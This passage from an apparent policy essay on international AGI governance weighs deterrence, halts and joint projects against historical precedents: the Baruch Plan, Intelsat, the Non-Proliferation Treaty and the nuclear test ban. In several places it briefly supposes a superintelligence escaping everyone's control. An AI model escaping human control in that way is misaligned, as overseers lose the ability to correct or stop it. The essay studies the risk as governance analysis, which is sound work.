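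MAIM's threats may also be too weak. Rehman and his colleagues argue that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or suffers an attack, so it might as well keep going and hope to avoid one. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether sabotage would be as reliable as nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats are useful even if they don't stop a determined state, because it would have to spend money on protection instead of research and might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack.

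The reply about protection also has a drawback. *Against racing to AGI* notes that if AI projects became secure against hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would be left, which it considers dangerously unstable. Dispersed computing would have a similar effect. If a holdout spread its training across twenty sites, attacking them all would no longer be a narrow strike, and the attacker could not be sure it had found every one.

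Some researchers at RAND prefer to make losing the race less harmful. Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should be able to withstand the arrival of AGI elsewhere, and they draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In the race model, such resilience lowers e, and it gives a state less reason to attack whoever is ahead. But it would not help against a superintelligence that escaped everyone's control.

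### Whether members would carry out their threats

A threat influences a holdout only if its government believes that the members will carry it out. Small tariffs are fairly credible, because they can benefit the countries that impose them if foreign exporters cut their prices to keep customers. A full trade embargo on China would be far more expensive for members, who would lose goods that they can't easily buy elsewhere, including the refined rare earths that chip-making depends on. Their own exporters would also press for exceptions, and if one member made an exception, companies in the others would demand the same.

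American chip policy shows how commitments can weaken even when only one government is involved. In January 2025 the Biden administration published its "AI Diffusion Rule", which required licences worldwide for advanced chips, but the government never enforced it. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a November rule replaced it with more targeted controls and removed its limits on exporting model weights. A holdout might conclude that it only has to wait for the next administration.

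Threats of force against a nuclear power are even harder to believe. Suppose the members think a holdout's programme has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a strike would stop it half the time, and a nuclear war would be as bad as the catastrophe. A strike would then make sense only if it carried less than a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war. If the members put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent, the limit falls to 0.5 per cent. China would therefore take the threat seriously only if it believed the members were very frightened of AGI.

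Countries that had agreed to halt AGI development could more easily convince a holdout such as China that they feared its programme, since they would have given up their own out of the same fear. A joint project would have to argue that AGI is safe enough for its members to build but dangerous enough in China to risk a war. That argument has some merit, because a hurried programme may be far more dangerous than a patient one. But a government that suspects the project of wanting a monopoly would probably see the argument as an excuse.

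Hendrycks and Khoja think a vague threat can still work. American generals have suggested they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested exactly where the limit lies. This is weak evidence, since rivals may have had other reasons not to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect that sabotage will seem more justified than it does now as governments come to understand what superintelligence could do.

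The MIRI team describes how a halt could collapse before anyone uses force. A state may rush to build superintelligence if it thinks it can finish before anyone stops it. If the other states have chips of their own and aren't sure that sabotage will work, they may leave the agreement and join the race. Members of a joint project who had the same doubts could speed up without leaving it.

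## What happened when great powers stayed outside earlier regimes

Governments have tried before to control a powerful technology together while a great power stayed outside. The closest parallel to the AGI proposals is the 1946 effort to control atomic energy, when governments had to choose between an international project and a ban. In three later cases, covering satellite communications, the spread of nuclear weapons and nuclear testing, the members went ahead even though some states they wanted had not joined.

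### Atomic energy: the Acheson-Lilienthal report

When the United States used the first atomic bombs in August 1945, no other country had any. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the government's chief science advisers, expected the American and British lead to last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada called for international control of atomic energy. Two months later the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee under Dean Acheson to study how it might work.

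Acheson's committee asked five consultants for a plan. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity company. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, shaped most of the result, which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, first considered the obvious solution, a treaty that banned atomic weapons and sent inspectors to check. They unanimously rejected it, for several reasons:

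- Atomic power and atomic bombs need mostly the same mines, plants and materials. An inspector who found a plant would still have to find out what its owner intended to do with the product.
- Each state would suspect the others of cheating, and the suspicion would itself be a reason to start a secret programme.
- Inspectors who did no research would fall behind, and they could not look for a kind of factory they had never heard of.
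- The work would be dull, and the people under inspection would resent it. One plant for enriching uranium would need about 300 inspectors.

Barnard and colleagues concluded that an international body should do the dangerous nuclear work itself. Their Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make bomb material. Countries and companies could still do safer work under licence, such as medical research with radioactive materials. In AGI terms, the Authority would have been an exclusive project.

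If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, cheating would be much easier to recognise, because any other uranium mine would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. The Authority would also attract better scientists than an inspection agency could, because its scientists would be building something.

The consultants also planned for failure by having the Authority spread its plants over several countries, so that if one state seized the plants on its territory, others could do the same. The United States would hand over its knowledge and plants in stages and would not have to stop making bombs at the start, so it would still be ahead if the plan collapsed during the transition. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped rival at most one year out of five.

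### Baruch's punishments and the Soviet ban

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the international authority and added punishment for violations. The Soviet Union and the other four permanent members of the Security Council could veto UN sanctions. Baruch wanted no veto in atomic matters, because a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

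Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, reports that Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had unanimously opposed this addition as unworkable. They accepted that their plan could only give warning of a violation, after which the other countries would have about a year to respond, if necessary by war. Baruch thought this was not enough security. He also weakened the plan in one respect, by replacing international ownership of uranium mines with a vaguer "dominion", partly because mining companies objected to ownership.

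The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered on 19 June with a draft treaty to ban the production and use of atomic weapons. States would have three months to destroy their stocks and six months to pass laws against violations, according to the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report from that week. Arrangements for checking compliance would come afterwards.

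| Question | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| What comes first? | Working controls, then the end of American bombs | Destruction of all bombs, then controls |
| Who runs the dangerous plants? | The international authority | Each state |
| How far may inspectors go? | Free access to every member's territory | Only as far as national sovereignty allows |
| Who can stop a punishment? | Nobody | Any permanent member of the Security Council |

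The American and Soviet plans would each have put the other side at greater risk. The United States had sent most of its wartime army home, while the Soviet Union had kept large forces in Europe. Truman wrote to Baruch in July that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm. If the Americans had destroyed their bombs first, they would have had only Moscow's word that it was not building its own.

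The Soviet Union also had reasons to distrust the American plan. Soviet leaders would have had to admit foreigners to their mines and factories, and the body that sent them would have answered to a United Nations in which most members sided with the United States. The United States never said exactly when it would give up its bombs, and in July 1946, during the talks, it tested two more at Bikini Atoll. Even after giving up its weapons, it would have kept the people who knew how to make them, while the Soviet Union had not yet built one.

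### Whether better terms would have changed the Soviet answer

David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, uses documents from Stalin's papers to show how Moscow handled the talks. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. His foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, denounced the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. But in November 1946 Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for lacking international control, and Stalin agreed to propose permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

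Wu thinks the United States missed a chance to bargain in 1947, when the Soviet Union offered to let the control body decide some matters by majority vote. She also mentions the idea that American acceptance of Soviet control over Eastern Europe might have won concessions on inspection, though she says nobody can prove or disprove it.

The Soviet record suggests that an agreement was unlikely. Holloway does not think Stalin and Molotov necessarily considered one possible, or even desirable. Gromyko wrote forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. That is one official's recollection, but it fits the date of the crash programme. American concessions on the veto would have removed a Soviet objection, but the Soviet Union would still have wanted a bomb.

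### The vote of December 1946 and the Soviet bomb

Ten members of the Atomic Energy Commission voted on 30 December 1946 for a report that largely followed the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. According to a cable by the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), Gromyko's main objections were that the control system was not clearly part of the Security Council's, that the limits on the veto amounted to rewriting the UN Charter, and that a ban on atomic weapons should have been the first step.

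The Baruch Plan won ten of twelve votes in the UN Atomic Energy Commission, but the Soviet Union, the state most likely to build the next bomb, had not agreed and could veto the plan in the Security Council. By early 1947 the plan was effectively dead, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history. The commission admitted a stalemate in May 1948, and the talks stopped in November 1949.

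Both sides kept working on bombs in the meantime. The American stockpile grew from 9 bombs in 1946 to 170 in 1949, according to figures the US government later declassified. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, a little over three years after Baruch's speech, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. Wu reports that American officials had expected the Soviets to take anywhere from five to twenty-five years. Spies had helped, especially Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied the American plutonium bomb.

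Attempts to keep nuclear materials from the Soviet Union had not worked either. From 1944 the United States and Britain bought up much of the world's best uranium ore, including ore from the Belgian Congo, but the Soviet Union got what it needed from Central Asia and the parts of Europe it occupied or dominated. Wu notes that prospectors later found uranium where nobody had expected it in 1946.

The United States also became less willing to share with its allies. In April 1946 Truman told the British that wartime promises of cooperation covered only basic science, and an American law passed that summer made it illegal to share more. Britain had voted for the Baruch Plan, but after the plan failed it became another competitor. Its government secretly decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952.

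### Whether the authority or the ban could have survived

The ten states that voted for the plan could have set up an authority without the Soviet Union, but the authority's warning system would not have worked on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union would have broken no promise by mining uranium, and the authority would have had no right to search for Soviet mines. If the members had given up their own weapons, the Soviet Union would have been the only country with an atomic bomb in 1949.

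The American plan had a safeguard against this outcome, because the United States would keep its bombs until the controls worked. With the Soviet Union outside, the controls would never have worked, so the transition would have stopped at an early stage. The exclusive project would have become a leading coalition of allies who shared research and relied on an American arsenal. This might have had some advantages over what actually happened, such as fewer separate programmes in the West, but the allies would have had the same rival and no reason to stop building bombs.

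A ban without the Soviet Union would also have left the Americans exposed, but perhaps less than it seems. Gromyko's draft required states to destroy their bombs, but not the plants that made the material for them. A United States that had destroyed its nine bombs could have made new ones, probably within a year or so, once it knew it needed them. In September 1949 it learned of the Soviet test within days, when an American weather aircraft collected radioactive dust over the Pacific. Baruch assumed that nobody would start a war with only one bomb. The members of a ban might have had time to rearm, provided they kept their plants and staff and reacted quickly. They would have had much less time if the Soviet Union had waited to test until it had ten bombs.

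In 1946 the Soviet Union refused the American proposal for an international authority, and the United States refused the Soviet proposal for a ban. This supports the view that a halt can be as vulnerable to a frontier state's refusal as a joint project is. The ban looked simpler because each state would have kept its own plants and nobody would have had to run an international company. But both proposals failed for much the same reason, because neither government would weaken itself before it could check what the other was doing.

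The case also shows that a leader can badly misjudge its lead. Most American officials expected their atomic monopoly to last longer than it did, which probably made them less willing to compromise. The monopoly gave them little leverage even while it lasted. Wu observes that the bomb was too destructive to use for influencing the rapid political changes of those years, including Communist victories in Czechoslovakia and China.

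The parallel with AGI is weakest on the kind of danger involved. A bomb does not act on its own, and a second country's bombs did not make the first country's more likely to explode by mistake. After 1949 each side could deter the other by threatening to strike back. People lived with the failure of the Baruch Plan for decades, though at great cost and sometimes close to war. That doesn't show they could live with a careless second developer of superintelligence, because threats against a system's owners can't deter a system that has escaped their control.

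### Satellite communications: Intelsat and Intersputnik

Intelsat, the model for MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI, began in August 1964, when the United States and a group of mostly Western countries signed an interim agreement to create a single worldwide network of communications satellites. Members voted in proportion to their investment. Comsat, an American company that Congress had created for the project, managed the system and held about 61 per cent of the votes at the start.

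Any state in the International Telecommunication Union, including the Soviet Union, could join Intelsat. But the Soviet Union made few international telephone calls, so it would have had a small share and few votes in an organisation that an American company ran. It also had its own satellites. The first Intelsat satellite reached orbit on 6 April 1965, and the first successful Soviet communications satellite, Molniya 1, followed on 23 April.

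In 1968 the Soviet Union and its allies proposed a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in which each state would have one vote. Nine socialist countries, including Cuba and Mongolia, signed its founding agreement in Moscow in November 1971, but no large Western state joined.

Intelsat's members carried on without the Soviet Union. Their permanent agreement, signed three months before Intersputnik's and in force from 1973, reduced the American role and let members use other systems. Members had to consult Intelsat before using another system for international traffic, to ensure that the two networks would not interfere with each other and that Intelsat would not suffer significant economic harm. Intelsat lost some customers and some countries had to pay for extra ground stations, but the harm was small. The Soviet Union joined Intelsat in 1991, after twenty-seven years outside.

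The two superpowers used both networks for their most sensitive traffic. Under a 1971 agreement, they moved the emergency "hotline" between Washington and Moscow to satellites, with one circuit through Intelsat and another through Molniya, so the line could keep working if one system failed.

Intelsat shows that the United States can share a strategic technology with its allies and keep most of the control, and that such an organisation can grow while its main rival stays outside. It offers almost no evidence about how an outsider would affect an AGI project. A second satellite network endangers nobody, and Intelsat's members gained no power over the Soviet Union by arriving first. They had no reason to launch untested satellites to stay ahead of Intersputnik.

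### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

By the time governments tried again to control nuclear weapons, five states had them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, was meant to stop the number from growing. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return they could use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the states with weapons promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Article IX defined a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967.

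The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in March 1970, after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other states had ratified it. France and China stayed out, although both already had nuclear weapons. France did not want to endorse a system that the two superpowers had designed, but said it would behave as if it were a member. China denounced the treaty as an attempt by the superpowers to keep their monopoly.

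| State | Position | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| France | Joined in August 1992 | First test in 1960 |
| China | Joined in March 1992 | First test in 1964 |
| India | Never joined | Tests in 1974 and 1998 |
| Pakistan | Never joined | Tests in 1998 |
| Israel | Never joined | Neither confirms nor denies having them |
| North Korea | Joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 | Six tests from 2006 to 2017 |

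India objected that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permanently divided the world into states that could have nuclear weapons and states that could not. India also had a nuclear-armed neighbour, China, with which it had fought a war in 1962. Pakistan would not join without India. Israel, which had fought several wars with its neighbours, would not give up nuclear weapons that it did not acknowledge having.

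West Germany and Japan, which both relied on the United States for protection, ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and 1976 without waiting for France and China to join. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporters of nuclear technology responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which set common rules for sales. The United States and others imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan after their 1998 tests but dropped most of them within a few years. In 2008 the group allowed nuclear trade with India, a large country that still had not joined the treaty, because the group's members now wanted India's business and friendship more than they wanted to punish it.

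The treaty helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states lower than many people had expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine had them in 2025. American guarantees to allies also helped. Each new arsenal added danger, especially between India and Pakistan, but none let its owner disarm or dominate the existing powers. The states that gave up the option of a bomb therefore did not lose everything when a neighbour refused to do the same, and most of them stayed in the treaty.

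France and China eventually joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gives some hope that other holdouts will join later, but the treaty required little of them. Both counted as nuclear-weapon states, so they could join without dismantling any bombs. India had missed the cut-off date for that status by seven years and would have had to disarm. A halt on AI could copy this concession by letting every state keep the models it had when the agreement began. A frontier state that joined late would then lose little, but the offer would also reward the states that raced hardest before that date.

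North Korea's case is less encouraging. It got reactor technology and training while it was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and then left. Article X lets a member withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions after the first North Korean test in 2006, but North Korea kept building weapons. The other members have stayed in the treaty, which had also survived India's first nuclear test in 1974.

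### The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids every nuclear explosion. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with India voting against. The treaty takes effect only 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it. These states took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva and had nuclear power or research reactors.

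Several governments, including those of Britain, China and Russia, wanted the rule so that they would not have to give up testing while India, Israel and Pakistan could still test. India saw the rule as an attempt to force it to join. It had already objected that the treaty did nothing to make the existing nuclear powers disarm, and it blocked the Geneva conference from approving the text. Australia then took the treaty to the General Assembly, where no single state could block it.

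The treaty is still not in force. At the end of 2025 nine of the 44 states were missing:

- India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed.
- The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel had signed but not ratified. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, by 51 votes to 48. Opponents doubted that anyone could detect small tests, or that American weapons would stay reliable without testing.
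- Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, which it said put it on an equal footing with the United States.

Testing has nevertheless almost stopped. States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1996, about forty a year. From 1999 to the end of 2025, only North Korea tested openly. The signatories also built most of the treaty's monitoring system without waiting for the last ratifications. Its roughly 300 stations check for underground shocks, sounds in the air and ocean, and radioactive traces, and they detected all six North Korean tests.

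The entry-into-force rule did not make the missing states join. As with the minimum-participation rules discussed earlier, they lost little by refusing, because they expected the others to refrain from testing anyway. The established nuclear powers had already learned a great deal from their own tests and could maintain their weapons with computer simulations. Each also knew that if it resumed testing, its rivals probably would too. In October 2025 President Trump said the United States would test on an equal basis with others, but his energy secretary soon explained that no nuclear explosions were planned.

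North Korea's nuclear tests did not end this restraint, since North Korea mostly learned from them what the older nuclear powers had known for decades. A series of tests by the United States, Russia or China would threaten the ban more, because the other two might fear falling behind. The harm an outsider does to the test ban therefore depends on which state it is, and the same would be true of an AI halt.

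The test ban is a hopeful precedent for a halt to AI training, because it shows that states can start to observe a limit and check one another before a treaty takes legal effect. But a nuclear explosion shakes the ground, and instruments in other countries can record it without the testing state's permission. Nobody can detect an AI training run this way, so an informal halt would be much harder to check. States would also have to give up more, since under the test ban those with modern arsenals gave up only further improvement of a weapon they already had.

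### How much harm one outsider can do

The four regimes lasted or failed mostly according to what a single capable outsider could do to the members:

| Regime | Great powers outside | What one capable outsider could do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| International atomic authority, 1946 | Soviet Union | Build bombs while the members gave theirs up | Never began |
| Intelsat | Soviet Union until 1991 | Run a second network and take some customers | Grew for decades |
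| Non-Proliferation Treaty | France and China until 1992 | Add an arsenal and frighten its neighbours | Lasted, with four more nuclear states |
| Test-ban treaty | United States and China have not ratified; Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 | Improve its weapons and tempt rivals to test | Not in force, but widely observed |

Technology alone does not explain the difference, because three of the four cases concern nuclear energy. Under the 1946 plan, the members would eventually have given up all their bombs, so a single programme, hidden or declared, could have ended the safety of them all. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised much less. The main powers kept their weapons, so a new nuclear state faced opponents who could strike back, and many states without weapons had a protector that could retaliate for them.

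This suggests that an agreement can tolerate outsiders if it requires its members to give up less. A leading coalition that kept its own AI, or a group of states that halted development but kept their chips and staff, would be closer to the position of the nuclear powers in 1970 than to that of the atomic authority. But the nuclear powers could tolerate outsiders because they could deter them. Deterrence might also work against a government that used AGI as a weapon, but it would not protect against a government losing control of its AGI.

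Whether members could wait for an absent power also depended on how much time they had. Intelsat waited twenty-seven years for the Soviet Union, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty was in force for twenty-two before France and China joined. The supporters of the atomic authority had thirty-two months between the vote and the Soviet test. A joint AGI project that was seven months ahead of China would have even less time to persuade it to join.
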